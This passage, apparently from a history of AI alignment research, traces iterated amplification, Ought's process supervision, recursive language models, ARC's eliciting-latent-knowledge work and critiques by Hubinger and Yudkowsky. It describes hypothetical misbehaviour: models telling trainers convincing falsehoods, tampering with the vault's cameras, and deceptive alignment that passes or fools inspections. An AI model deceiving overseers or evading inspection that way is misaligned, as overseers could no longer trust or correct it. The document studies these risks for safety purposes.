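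Wu and colleagues said they would have preferred to ask about the book itself and let labellers go back to the original text when something looked wrong. GPT-3's short context window prevented this, and doing it would also have made the task harder for labellers and more complicated to set up.

### Warning signs in the tree

Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single point in the tree, because the final summary contained the mistakes from every level. Training also kept changing the lower summaries, so the model was always working on text slightly different from what it had trained on. Labellers agreed with each other less when that text was incoherent, so their judgements became less reliable at the levels where training most depended on them.

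Training on the full tree gave the most discouraging result. Models trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages and the summary combining them did about as well on whole books as models trained on every part of the tree. The last large full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it at every level.

Wu and colleagues had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug or bad luck. They had not tuned the training settings of their largest models. They had also drawn only about a third of the reinforcement learning tasks from original passages, although such tasks make up most of the tree.

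Amplification relies on the model getting better as training moves on to harder questions, but here that training made no measurable difference. A hopeful interpretation is that the model learned to summarise at the bottom of the tree and could then do it higher up with little extra teaching, which would mean it needs less supervision. There are many other possible causes, so the result doesn't show that training on harder questions could never help.

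Some errors came from splitting the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks a character for "their hand", and the model reported a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter shows that the request was for a dance. Ought's film-review judges had made a similar mistake when critics called adults "kids". Wu and colleagues also worried that the method could miss details in mysteries that become important only many chapters later, and feelings that build up through small hints. These hints may each be too minor for a chapter summary even when together they form a major theme of the book.

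They thought that a model that learned to split a book might avoid some of these errors. An informal test gave this idea some support. When they put a question about the book into the prompt at every step, the final text answered it correctly in 29 of 100 cases, compared with 10 of 100 for ordinary summaries. With the question in the prompt, the model can keep relevant details that would otherwise be lost. However, they had to run the whole tree again for each new question.

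### Ought's case for supervising the process

Ought kept using decomposition after its experiments with people ended, but the purpose was now to control how models reach their answers. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) distinguishes two ways to build an AI system. Developers of an outcome-based system adjust all its parts until the final results score well. Developers of a process-based system build each part to do a job that people understand, and trust the result because the steps make sense.

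To advise someone on whether to take iron supplements, an outcome-based system could learn from the health of people who followed its advice. A process-based system would search for studies, check whether each one was a randomised trial on similar people, discard those with a high risk of bias, and summarise the rest. The book project was process-based, since labellers judged each summary separately and no reward passed from one summary to another.

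Ought gave two reasons to prefer supervising process over outcomes, both of which had also been used to argue for amplification. Many important tasks take too long to produce results, and a system that isn't trained on outcome measures can't learn to game them.

Both reasons depend on factored cognition. Ought said the fundamental problem was reducing long tasks to short ones that make sense on their own, and its experiments had not shown how often people can do that. Judging steps in advance also rules out surprises like AlphaGo's move 37, and people can still approve a bad step because it looks good.

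Ought said that process-based systems were still ahead in 2022, because most software used machine learning only for small, separate steps. But in computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems had replaced more structured ones and performed much better. Developers can almost always improve a score by training all the parts together, and the parts then stop having a clear meaning. Ought hoped developers could prevent this by rejecting any change that made a component harder to understand, but admitted that this was much less stable than the pull towards training on outcomes. It thought the world would still be in good shape if most systems were largely process-based, with small amounts of training on outcomes.

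### A tutorial and three case studies

To get more people involved, Ought (2022) released a tutorial in October along with ICE, a tool for writing and inspecting programs that call language models many times. The tutorial, *Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022), turns amplification into a short program in which GPT-3 also does the person's job. GPT-3 splits each question into two to five subquestions, which can have subquestions of their own.

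Their example question was whether the supplement creatine affects thinking. Without subquestions, GPT-3's answer was that creatine had been shown to help people with dementia. With one layer of subquestions, the answer was that the evidence was mixed, and with two, that it was inconclusive. The answers that used subquestions sound more careful, but GPT-3 had no studies to consult, so the example doesn't show that they were more accurate. The program also had no distillation step, so answering questions didn't change GPT-3.

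In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues tested the approach on real tasks from Elicit, Ought's research assistant. A developer writes a simple way of splitting a task, runs it on questions with known answers, uses ICE to find the step that failed, improves that step and tries again. Unlike iterated amplification, this loop does not train the model. The table shows how the best version did on questions held back for testing, compared with Elicit's existing method, which picked the most relevant paragraph and answered from it.

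| Task | Existing method | Best version | Answers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a medical trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% | 48 |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? | 53% | 70% | 135 |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% | 100 |

The improvements are large, but they don't all come from splitting up the reasoning. For the placebo question, Reppert and colleagues first wrote steps that followed their own thinking: identify the groups in the trial, describe each group, then decide whether one received a placebo. They found that these steps contributed almost nothing, and that nearly all the improvement came from asking about every paragraph separately and combining the answers. A simple program that looked for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94%, though it could describe the placebo only 10% of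 the time.

On the other two tasks, part of the gain came from finding the right paragraphs and part from showing the model worked examples by an expert. Better paragraph selection raised accuracy on the language-processing papers from 38% to 55%, and the examples raised it to 69%. Reppert and colleagues said that their decompositions mostly helped the model make better use of long documents. That is useful for a product but provides little evidence about supervising work that people can't judge, and the developers always had the correct answers.

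Reppert and colleagues expected models to take over writing and fixing decompositions. They left distillation, which would reduce the compute needed for long chains of calls, for later work. They also expected outcome-based training to eventually overtake process supervision unless developers had much better tools for supervising processes.

### Once models could read whole books

Models could read only a little text at once, which shaped the book project, but that limit has largely gone. A book of two hundred 600-token passages is 120,000 tokens long, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, can read 272,000. Developers could now train a single model to summarise a whole book, the step that Wu and colleagues left out.

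Researchers continued to use the tree of summaries, mostly without the human training. *BooookScore* (2023) compared it with a simpler method in which a model reads a book in order and keeps updating one summary. The tree produced more coherent but sometimes less detailed summaries. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) tried to restore lost meaning by giving the model relevant parts of the original text when it combined summaries. Wu and colleagues had wanted to give their labellers similar access to the original text. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) still used a tree for books too long for the model's context window.

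Checking a summary remains difficult. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can find false statements in summaries of novel extracts 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long. Finding the errors requires comparing distant chapters, so checking one passage at a time isn't enough. This is also a problem for factored evaluation, unless whoever splits up the checking knows which chapters to compare.

### Models that call themselves

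A model may not be able to use all of a text that fits in its context window. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, found that GPT-5's answers got worse as texts grew longer, and declined faster when the question depended on more of the text. In their system, the text is stored as a variable outside the model. The model writes code to search it, cut it up and send pieces to other copies of itself or to a smaller model. This resembles amplification, except that a model instead of a person decides how to split each question.

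They tested GPT-5 with different limits on the number of levels of recursion. With no levels, it could write code but not call other models. With one level, it could call a smaller version of GPT-5, and with more levels, those smaller models could call other models too. In OOLONG, a model has to label nearly every entry in a long list and then count the labels, while in OOLONG-Pairs it has to consider nearly every pair of entries. The numbers are scores out of 100.

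| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code only | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a large body of code | 24 | 58 | 62 | 66 | 58 |
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 0 | 88 | 91 | 92 | 92 |
| OOLONG | 44 | 36 | 56 | 57 | 58 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 44 | 58 | 66 | 76 |

For the first two tasks, most of the gain came from keeping the text outside the model, not from recursion. Some of those texts were too long for GPT-5 to read. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94 on the research questions when it could keep the documents in a file. Recursion clearly mattered for OOLONG-Pairs, where code without recursion had to rely on tricks such as keyword searches. The 12-point gain on OOLONG is less certain, since it amounts to about six questions out of 50.

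Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 long reasoning problems made up of linked subproblems. Its score rose from 39% to 51% when it could use recursion, and to 66% when the researchers added hints on how to split the problems. In mathematics, recursion without hints lowered its score from 26% to 6%, while recursion with hints raised it to 32%. So the model could benefit from a good decomposition but couldn't always find one. The people who wrote the hints were doing work that amplification assigns to a person.

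More recursion made weaker models perform worse. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 48 on OOLONG with one level of recursion and 26 with two. It often wrote faulty code, and with more levels its helpers did too.

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of the work with two other open models. On OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0% alone, 42% with one level of recursion and 34% with two. Kimi K2 scored 87% alone, 60% with one level and 55% with two. Each test had only 20 questions. DeepSeek's 0% is also misleading, because the model found the answers but wrote them in the wrong format.

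Recursion made DeepSeek much slower and less accurate, even on easy tasks. Without recursion, it could find a single phrase in a long text in 3.6 seconds with perfect accuracy, but with two levels of recursion it took 344.5 seconds and was right 70% of the time. In one case, it was supposed to find made-up "magic numbers" in the text but listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead.

In theory, most of the benefit should come from deep recursion. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that a fixed number of levels of recursion gives a model no more power than summarising its own work as it goes. If the number of levels can grow with the problem, a model with a context window of polynomial size can solve anything in EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. An ordinary model with the same window can solve only problems in P. These results assume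 a model that makes no mistakes, but current models do make them.

Training may help with that. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a much larger model using recursion, and its scores on four other tasks improved by a median of 28%. But it learned by copying a stronger model rather than from its own amplified answers. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that learn to open a separate context for each subproblem and pass back only the answer. This keeps each context short, but the model that asked the question doesn't see how the answer was reached, so it can only catch a mistake by checking the answer in some other way.

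## Why did Paul Christiano move on to other training strategies?

Christiano moved on from iterated amplification, without rejecting it, because he came to believe that AI systems would know important things it could never bring out, however well people split up their questions. He made this argument in June 2020, the year before OpenAI published its mixed results on summarising books, and it doesn't depend on them. He looked for cases in which iterated amplification would fail, proposed a successor to handle them, and then tested the successor the same way.

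### What Alice is thinking

Suppose a model predicts what Alice will say next. Its developers can check the predictions by waiting for her to speak. To predict well, the model may have learned a lot about what Alice is thinking. But the developers can't check its answer to "What is Alice thinking?", so they can't reliably reward it for answering correctly. Christiano called this kind of knowledge inaccessible information.

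Christiano counted information as accessible if people could check it themselves at least once during training, or if a model that learned to give checkable answers would also give correct answers about it. For instance, a model that learns to predict the next minute, hour and day might also predict the next month, though he wasn't sure it would. He counted all other information as inaccessible.

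Developers could still train the model to talk about Alice's thoughts by rewarding answers that are plausible and consistent with each other. Christiano objected that two very different models could earn that reward. An honest model would describe its picture of Alice, while a strategic one would work out which answer its trainers would find most convincing. The strategic model might be simpler, because it only has to predict its trainers' reactions, whereas the honest one needs an extra mechanism for describing thoughts. The strategic model would also earn more reward whenever the truth sounded slightly wrong to the people judging. One reader suggested that honesty should take less computation, because a strategic model has to work out the truth and then decide what to say. Another doubted that the difference was large, since an honest model also has to decide which true things to say.

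Amplification doesn't obviously help a person understand a model's intuitive judgments. Asked why it expects some software to be hard to maintain, the model may have only a hunch that has usually been right. Christiano later traced the difficulty to gradient descent, the procedure that gradually adjusts a network until it fits its data. Finding a good model of the world this way takes far more computation than the finished network can do when it answers a question, and produces too many intermediate results for the network to store. The person therefore can't divide the search among helpers. Barnes saw the same problem in debate.

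### Why not do without that knowledge?

To show why this could be dangerous, Christiano imagined a company that made every decision by running trials and picking the option that scored better on something easy to measure. The company would sacrifice everything it couldn't measure, so its software would become impossible to maintain, its customers would lose patience, and it would get into trouble with regulators. People who could get only checkable answers from their AI systems would be in a similar position. A rival system that could plan with everything it knew about technology, politics and other people would outcompete them.

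Christiano saw an asymmetry between helpful and harmful systems. To help people flourish, a system needs to know how well things are really going for them, which depends on many things they can't check, such as whether someone is manipulating them. A harmful system only needs some long-term goal that it can measure and that is easier to reach with more influence. For example, it might be possible to tell which plan produces more paperclips but not which leads to a good future for people.

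Christiano wrote that he didn't find it very plausible that amplification or debate could be "a scalable AI alignment solution on their own", because some knowledge would never come up during amplification or reach the distilled model. When a reader asked whether he had become more pessimistic, he said he hadn't. He was trying to identify the hard cases for iterated amplification, and he suspected they would be hard for other methods too. He still called it "by far our best concrete alignment strategy to scale up", though he saw a significant chance that completely different ideas would make most of its details obsolete. These views are consistent because the best available method could still fail for sufficiently capable systems.

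### Learning the prior

About a month later, Christiano proposed a way to reach some of this knowledge, which he called "learning the prior" and which later became known as imitative generalisation. A prior is a set of beliefs about what is likely, held before seeing the evidence. A neural network has something like a built-in prior, because many rules may fit its training data and it tends to learn some kinds of rule rather than others. Christiano worried that the network would often learn rules a person would not choose, and so could go wrong on new cases.

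Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, explained it with photographs of dogs. Suppose that every husky in the training photos is standing on snow. A network may learn that a picture with a lot of white in its bottom half shows a husky, and then fail when it sees a husky on grass. People would find that rule absurd even if they had never heard of huskies. Imitative generalisation puts their judgement to use as follows:

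1. A search procedure proposes some background knowledge, z, such as a page of notes on how to recognise each breed.
2. People say how plausible z is in itself, and a model learns to predict their judgements.
3. People take z as given and estimate how likely each breed is for one photo at a time. Another model learns to predict these estimates, so that it can cover the whole training set.
4. The search adjusts z to find the version, z*, that best combines plausibility with accurate predictions. People keep supplying judgements as z changes.
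5. People use z* to label a random sample of the new photos. A final model learns to copy them and labels the rest.

In symbols, the search looks for

z* = argmax_z [ log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y | x, z) ],

where the sum runs over all training photos x and their correct labels y. P_H(z) is how plausible people find z, and P_H(y | x, z) is the probability they give to the correct label when they rely on z. Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities.

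Here is an example with invented numbers and ten training photos. The scores use natural logarithms, and the higher score wins.

| Background knowledge z | Plausibility of z | Probability given to each correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 1 in 100 | 90% | −5.7 |
| If the bottom half of the photo is mostly white, the dog is a husky | 1 in 100,000 | 95% | −12.0 |

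The snow rule fits the photos slightly better, but it loses because people find it so implausible. People who rely on the winning description will then recognise a husky on grass. But with 128 or more photos like these, the snow rule's better fit would outweigh its implausibility and it would win, unless the search found a more accurate description of the dog.

People generalize from the old photos to the new ones with the help of z*, and the final model only imitates their answers on more photos of the same kind. This keeps its answers good on average but doesn't rule out rare catastrophes. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 human answers, then gives 10,000 of its own, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of behaving catastrophically on each question, in training or in use. There is about a 90% chance that it never does so in training and a 63% chance that it does so at least once in use. When a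 reader raised this problem, Christiano agreed that it would need a separate solution.

Imitative generalisation still had a use for amplification. A person with a few pages of notes can make only human-level predictions, so Christiano wanted z to be as large as a library. People would then need amplification or debate to use it. For example, two models could assume everything in z is true and debate what to predict about x, quoting only the relevant passages. Barnes explained that without z, a debate about something the model had learned from a huge dataset might have to go through the whole dataset again.

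### How can anyone judge a library?

Christiano was more hopeful after this proposal than he had been a month earlier, but said he was nowhere near a convincing argument that it would work. Searching for z might be much harder than training a network directly, in which case developers who used the method would fall behind those who didn't.

Nobody knew what form z should take. Text is easy to read but hard to search over, and it conveys poorly the skills that people learn by looking. Christiano first suggested that another model could represent a z too long to write down and produce parts of it on request. He later moved away from this and expected z to look much more like the network's own parameters.

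Barnes described a version in which z is a neural network with notes attached, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears." The notes could be wrong without making the predictions on the training photos any worse, for example if the search labelled a snow detector as a husky detector. People would have to notice that the supposed husky detector did not respond to ears, tail or coat, and rate z as implausible. The method therefore depends on people understanding what goes on inside a network.

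Assigning a prior to a very large z seems even harder for people. If z consists of 1,000 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is only about 1 in 23,000. If any claim is certainly false, that chance is zero. Real claims also depend on each other, so people can't simply multiply the probabilities, and no one can hold thousands of claims in mind at once.

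In 2022, Irving, Shah and Hubinger considered whether people could judge small groups of claims and work out from those the probability that all the claims are true. A four-sided die shows why this can fail. Any two of the claims "it landed on 1 or 2", "it landed on 1 or 3" and "it landed on 2 or 3" are both true a quarter of the time, but all three can never be true together. If the third claim is "it landed on 1 or 4" instead, any two are still both true a quarter of the time, but so are all three. Someone who looked only at single claims and pairs couldn't tell these cases apart. The method would therefore need a further assumption about how claims depend on each other, or a debater who could point out the exceptions.

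Another reader objected that people are bad at judging even simple claims in advance, which is why they need science. One answer was that people would only have to say whether a change made z more or less plausible, not give an exact number, and would have amplification to help them. That makes each judgement easier, but people still need a reliable way to judge how thousands of claims fit together.

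### Was he still pursuing amplification in 2021?

When a reader asked in 2021 whether anyone was still pursuing iterated amplification, Christiano replied that it was a plausible way to train superhuman systems but "still not really fleshed out", and that every specific version was unsatisfactory in some way. He thought inaccessible information limited how capable such systems could become.

The obfuscated arguments problem had also persuaded Christiano that the ability of the models limited the size of the trees of questions, though he still thought the trees could be arbitrarily large compared with what the overseer could handle. He had discussed some of these difficulties before 2018, but it hadn't been clear then whether they called for small adjustments or a fundamental change.

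Christiano saw imitative generalisation as "pretty contiguous" with iterated amplification, since it rested on very similar assumptions and HCH limited it in much the same way. He considered both to be training strategies rather than paradigms, each meant to align systems that earlier strategies couldn't. He already knew that imitative generalisation would need a lot more work to cover every case, and he was looking for the hardest cases.

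### Proposing a strategy and trying to break it

Christiano alternated between proposing a training strategy and looking for a plausible story in which it led to what he called egregious misalignment, meaning that an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he found one, he tried to improve or replace the strategy, even if the events in the story were unlikely. If he didn't, he made the strategy more precise until he either found such a story or had a strategy ready to test. This process led him from one strategy to the next, as the table shows.

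| Strategy | Story in which it fails | What he tried next |
|---|---|---|
| People rate videos of what a plan is predicted to lead to | The system finds a plan that secretly hacks the cameras and shows people a pleasing fiction | Give people AI assistants that point out what they missed |
| Iterated amplification | The system's model of the world covers events off camera, but nobody can split up the work of finding that model, so the assistants can't reveal the hacking | Search for a model of the world that people can understand |
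| Imitative generalisation | The best model describes only atoms, and adding facts about people makes it less plausible without improving its predictions | Find another way to connect the model to things people care about |

Christiano also checked whether his stories made sense, and noticed that the one about atoms was impossible as he had first told it, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But a system could still think in simpler terms that were just as unfamiliar to people, and the same problem would come up.

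Christiano preferred studying the worst case to relying on what happens in practice, partly because thinking of one way for an algorithm to fail is often faster than finding out how it usually behaves, and toy cases are easy to reason about. A strategy that works in the worst case should also work for future systems that nobody can study yet. This was also why he was wary of relying on recursive reward modelling. He put the chance of finding a strategy he couldn't break at 25–50%, and thought that finding a clear case in which alignment seemed impossible would also be useful.

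An obvious weakness of the method is that it depends on one person's sense of what counts as a plausible story. Christiano acknowledged that the problem was "incredibly imprecise", but argued that he could always fill in more detail and see whether a story remained plausible. He also didn't think theory could replace experiments. He guessed there was about an even chance that no major theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter.

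### Leaving OpenAI

Christiano had a doctorate in learning theory, as Filan mentioned on the podcast, and had expected to return to theoretical work. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in spring 2021, he said this was the main reason he had left OpenAI. He would probably have left sooner if Irving's departure hadn't put him in charge of the alignment team. He added that it was not entirely a coincidence that several others left around the same time, since many of the people he talked to most were leaving.

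Christiano had spent years at OpenAI largely because he wanted strong teams there to practise aligning the latest models, and he still recommended that work to others. His departure should therefore not be read as a verdict on OpenAI's experiments. When asked what work he was proudest of, he said it was either making training on human feedback practical or his theoretical work, from his early essays through iterated amplification to "getting a clear picture of the limits of iterated amplification" and starting his current project.

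The new organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), began with that theoretical project. Christiano hoped to hire about two researchers in 2021 and to find an algorithm that AI laboratories could adopt immediately and that would better prepare them for more capable systems. He thought he had about a 50% chance of finding one that looked like it should work on paper, and that most people around him considered this much less likely.

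### The diamond in the vault

ARC published its first technical report in December 2021. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to get a model to report what it knows instead of what a human judge would believe. They called this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and illustrated it with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery:

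1. A predictor learns what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions.
2. The system considers many sequences, including some too complicated for people to follow.
3. People judge the predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system carries out the sequence whose video looks best.

The best-looking video may come from a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or points the camera at a picture of it. The predictor must in some sense contain this information, because it correctly predicts what the camera will show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore proposed adding a "reporter", a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

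Two reporters would do equally well on those cases. A "direct translator" finds whatever represents the diamond inside the predictor and puts it into words. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would conclude. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the answer matters. If the people who label the training cases ever make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake. This is the problem of Alice's thoughts again, but here it is easier to say exactly what went wrong.

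### What ELK did with amplification

Christiano and colleagues considered amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling as ways to improve the training data. AI assistants could help people understand the world, much as scientists do, so that people could label harder cases correctly. The researchers assumed that the assistants were honest and as helpful as possible, to see whether any problem would remain. Christiano had by then decided that the most severe difficulties would arise even with such assistants.

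Christiano and colleagues argued that the approach could still fail, because "gradient descent is more efficient than science". For example, training a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation than training a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. If the vault's predictor had learned something about transistors that people and their assistants couldn't discover with the time and computation they had, it could use that to tamper with the camera without anyone noticing. Christiano and colleagues wanted a solution that needed only a little more computation than training the system without safeguards, so they couldn't just give the assistants more time.

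Imitative generalisation might close this gap, since it searches directly for the knowledge that predicts best. But the best z might not contain anything that people would recognise as a diamond or a robber. People could then use z to predict the video perfectly and still not know whether the diamond was there. Christiano and colleagues used the term "ontology identification" for the problem of matching a model's concepts to human ones, and ARC presented this problem as the core difficulty when it announced the report.

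The argument about science shows only that amplification might fail. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that someone might yet show that groups of people can learn whatever gradient descent can. They also assumed that the assistants worked, which set aside the doubts raised by Ought's experiments and OpenAI's debates. ELK is therefore an extra problem for amplification, and solving it wouldn't show that people can split up hard questions.

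Christiano and colleagues still gave amplification a part in their larger plan. If someone solved ELK, people with AI assistants could use imitative generalisation to find out what a powerful system would have learned, translate that into familiar concepts, and score possible futures. Another system could then train on the scores. They also said that if they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would push amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling as far as they could.

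### Attempts to single out the honest reporter

Since better data didn't seem to be enough, Christiano and colleagues looked for features of the human simulator that training could penalise. One idea was to penalise complexity, because a direct translator needs something like a dictionary, while a human simulator needs a model of how people think. But if the predictor is large and its concepts are unfamiliar enough, the dictionary may be more complicated than the model of human thinking.

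They also considered rewarding reporters that could answer early in the predictor's calculations. A direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed that a robber takes it, whereas a human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed what the camera shows. But if the robber tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out, the reporter could answer fastest by reporting that the diamond is safe as soon as it is clear that people will believe it is.

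Christiano gave a 50% chance that someone could solve ELK in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. ARC then offered prizes for new ideas. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers varied more, because a human simulator would give the same answer whenever the videos looked the same. ARC's *ELK prize results* gave a counterexample in which the reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video, so its answers vary without being any more honest. Other groups also worked on the problem, including EleutherAI, which described its research in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

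### From asking the model to analysing it

Christiano and colleagues had been most excited by a vaguer idea in the report, examining why a reporter's answers were consistent. A direct translator's answers would be consistent because of something in the predictor, while a human simulator's would be consistent because it had searched for a convincing story. In its later work, ARC also tries to explain why a network behaves as it does, but no longer focuses on training a reporter.

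According to one of its researchers, ARC's plan by 2026 was to watch a network's training to detect structure as it formed, use that structure to estimate how often the network would cause a catastrophe, and train the network until the estimate was acceptably low. The estimate must not depend on unseen behaviour resembling observed behaviour, because a deceptive model could behave well on every test and still do harm later.

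Suppose we want to know what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. If we check 1,000 numbers at random and 520 do, ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 52%. An estimator of ARC's kind might start from a reason to expect 50% and treat each number as independent of the others. The 1,000 checks then change only their own tiny part of the total, and the estimate becomes 50.000002%. The estimate could be badly wrong if the numbers have a hidden pattern, so the estimator also needs a way to use an explanation of the pattern once someone finds one.

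ARC can now estimate the average output of a simple kind of neural network from its parameters, more efficiently than by sampling. The method works for networks with random parameters, but training gives real networks a lot of structure. The researcher said ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify such structure and use it in an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

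Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of the programme closest to the vault problem, would identify outputs that look good for the wrong reasons. It was mostly on hold, and the researcher doubted that anyone at ARC could explain in detail how it would work.

Amplification has no role in this plan. If the methods work, ARC will still have to choose a goal to train towards. Christiano favoured an AI that keeps its user safe, helps them learn about the world, and leaves the hardest questions to the person they later become. He called this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

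## What objections did other researchers raise, and how were they answered?

Other researchers, like Christiano himself, looked for ways iterated amplification could fail. They asked whether the trained model would have the right aims, whether a tree of well-meaning people would stay well-meaning, whether hard problems can be divided at all, and whether the method could keep up with its rivals. Christiano accepted most of these as real difficulties but didn't think any was fatal. Only the worry about rivals clearly changed what he worked on.

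### A model with other aims

A model trained on good answers can still end up with a different goal. Suppose X learns to answer questions about bus routes as H and the helpers would. X might be trying to give their answers. Or it might have the goal of gaining more influence over the city's budget, and give the same answers during training because it expects the developers to change it otherwise. Researchers call the second case deceptive alignment, and training scores alone can't reveal it.

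Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* treats this as half of a larger problem. Outer alignment is the question of whether we would like a model that really tried to achieve its training objective, and inner alignment is the question of whether training will produce such a model. Imitative amplification mainly addresses outer alignment, because its target, HCH, is one that researchers can at least reason about. Hubinger thought that earlier writing on amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling had neglected inner alignment, so he added something to each proposal to address it.

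Six of the 11 proposals use some form of amplification. He paired them with two kinds of inspection:

- **Intermittent oversight** has H inspect X whenever the developers update the system that X imitates. H uses an earlier version of X, tools for looking inside the network, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.
- **Relaxed adversarial training** has H and the helpers estimate how likely X is to do something catastrophic. X then trains to lower that estimate while it learns its normal task.

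With intermittent oversight, X might become deceptive between inspections and hide it before the next one. The overseer is always at least as strong as the system X was imitating, but X may find a more efficient way to do the same work and become stronger than the overseer. Relaxed adversarial training could discourage deception from the start, but it also rewards X for looking harmless, so X may learn to pass the inspection without being safe.

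Hubinger suggested that overseers could check for myopia, a simpler property than deception. A myopic model optimizes only for how close its current answer is to the one HCH would give, not for what happens afterwards. It would therefore have no incentive to behave well now in order to achieve other goals later.

He also divided competitiveness into training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A proposal is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for. The table gives his assessment of four of the proposals.

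| Proposal | Outer alignment | Inner alignment | Training competitiveness | Performance competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation with intermittent oversight | Depends on whether HCH is safe | Inspectors must catch deception as soon as it appears | Probably good for reasoning and decisions, poor for fine motor control; X might never pass inspection | Depends on what HCH can do |
| Imitation with relaxed adversarial training | Depends on whether HCH is safe | Could prevent deception, but X may learn to fool the inspection | Needs more oversight, but X may be likelier to pass | Depends on what HCH can do |
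| Approval with relaxed adversarial training | Hard to guarantee, because models may game approval | X has an incentive to fool H, but may also be a better helper | Judgements may teach X more efficiently than examples | X can offer ideas no person would have, or bad ideas that sound good |
| Recursive reward modelling with relaxed adversarial training | Very uncertain | Myopia may be harder to check | Needs only feedback, but must work across many tasks | X can learn long-term strategies, but helpers may compete for control |

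Another of the six adds a reward when X helps H do well at a task, such as a debate. Hubinger favoured letting imitation dominate by the end of training, because HCH is easier to understand than whatever behaviour earns the most reward.

The comparison reports no experiments, and it leaves open whether anyone can reliably detect deception inside a network. The alignment researcher Alex Turner later rejected the division into inner and outer alignment. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023) summarises his criticism of the common plan to capture what people want in a training objective and then get the AI to care about nothing else. Turner argued that every step adds an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. If he is right, a model might be safe without caring only about matching HCH.

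Christiano didn't abandon amplification over this objection, because he thought other approaches to alignment would face the same problem. The problem later became central to the work of ARC, which tries to estimate the risk from models that behave well in every test and do harm afterwards. The experiments on puzzles and books don't address the objection, since they measured the quality of the models' answers and not the models' goals.

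### Can good people make up a bad system?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, questioned in March 2018 whether a team of aligned agents would itself be aligned. He borrowed an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which a person in a room who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. The room may converse well, but the person inside can't use it to order the meal they want. Similarly, kind people could carry out the steps of a computer program by hand without knowing what the program was for, and their kindness wouldn't affect what it did.

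Yudkowsky illustrated this with a thought experiment about many copies of someone who knows only arithmetic, could learn algebra in a day, and stops existing when the day ends. Together, the copies have to invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on calculus. He couldn't see how they would do it unless they were running a program that none of them understood.

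Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. But he thought misalignment had to come from a search for plans or answers that wasn't aimed at what people wanted. He planned to start with weak agents that did no such searching, combine them in ways that made them more capable without introducing that kind of search, and repeat. Whether this is possible depends on how far people can divide up thinking, and he hoped experiments on simple tasks would settle the disagreement.

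Yudkowsky saw one great advantage in exact imitation, which was that an exact copy of an honest programmer would add no hidden functions to a program. Testing can show that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but not that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send phone signals. However, a machine that could copy a person exactly would probably have to be more capable than that person, so developers would already need a way to trust it. If the copy is inexact, its safety depends on the kind of error. A slightly duller version of the programmer is probably safe, but one that merely passes for the programmer could hide anything people can't detect.

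Christiano said he didn't expect perfect imitation. He wanted a smarter overseer to look inside a weaker model for harmful side effects, and separate methods for preventing rare disasters. If either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed. His defence of the tree therefore relied on the same ability to inspect models that Hubinger's proposals needed. Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme didn't work as it stood, though he recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

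### The prize for criticisms

Also in March 2018, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He already knew of many problems and wanted arguments that nobody would find a way around them. He divided the money among three people.

Wei Dai received $5,000 for *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) and the discussion around it. Corrigibility here means, roughly, being helpful to users and keeping them in control. Dai argued that people can't pass on corrigibility in small pieces. A translator knows much that she couldn't write down and can use only when she reads a whole sentence. Helping someone may be similar, since it relies on an unspoken sense of what people usually mean and want.

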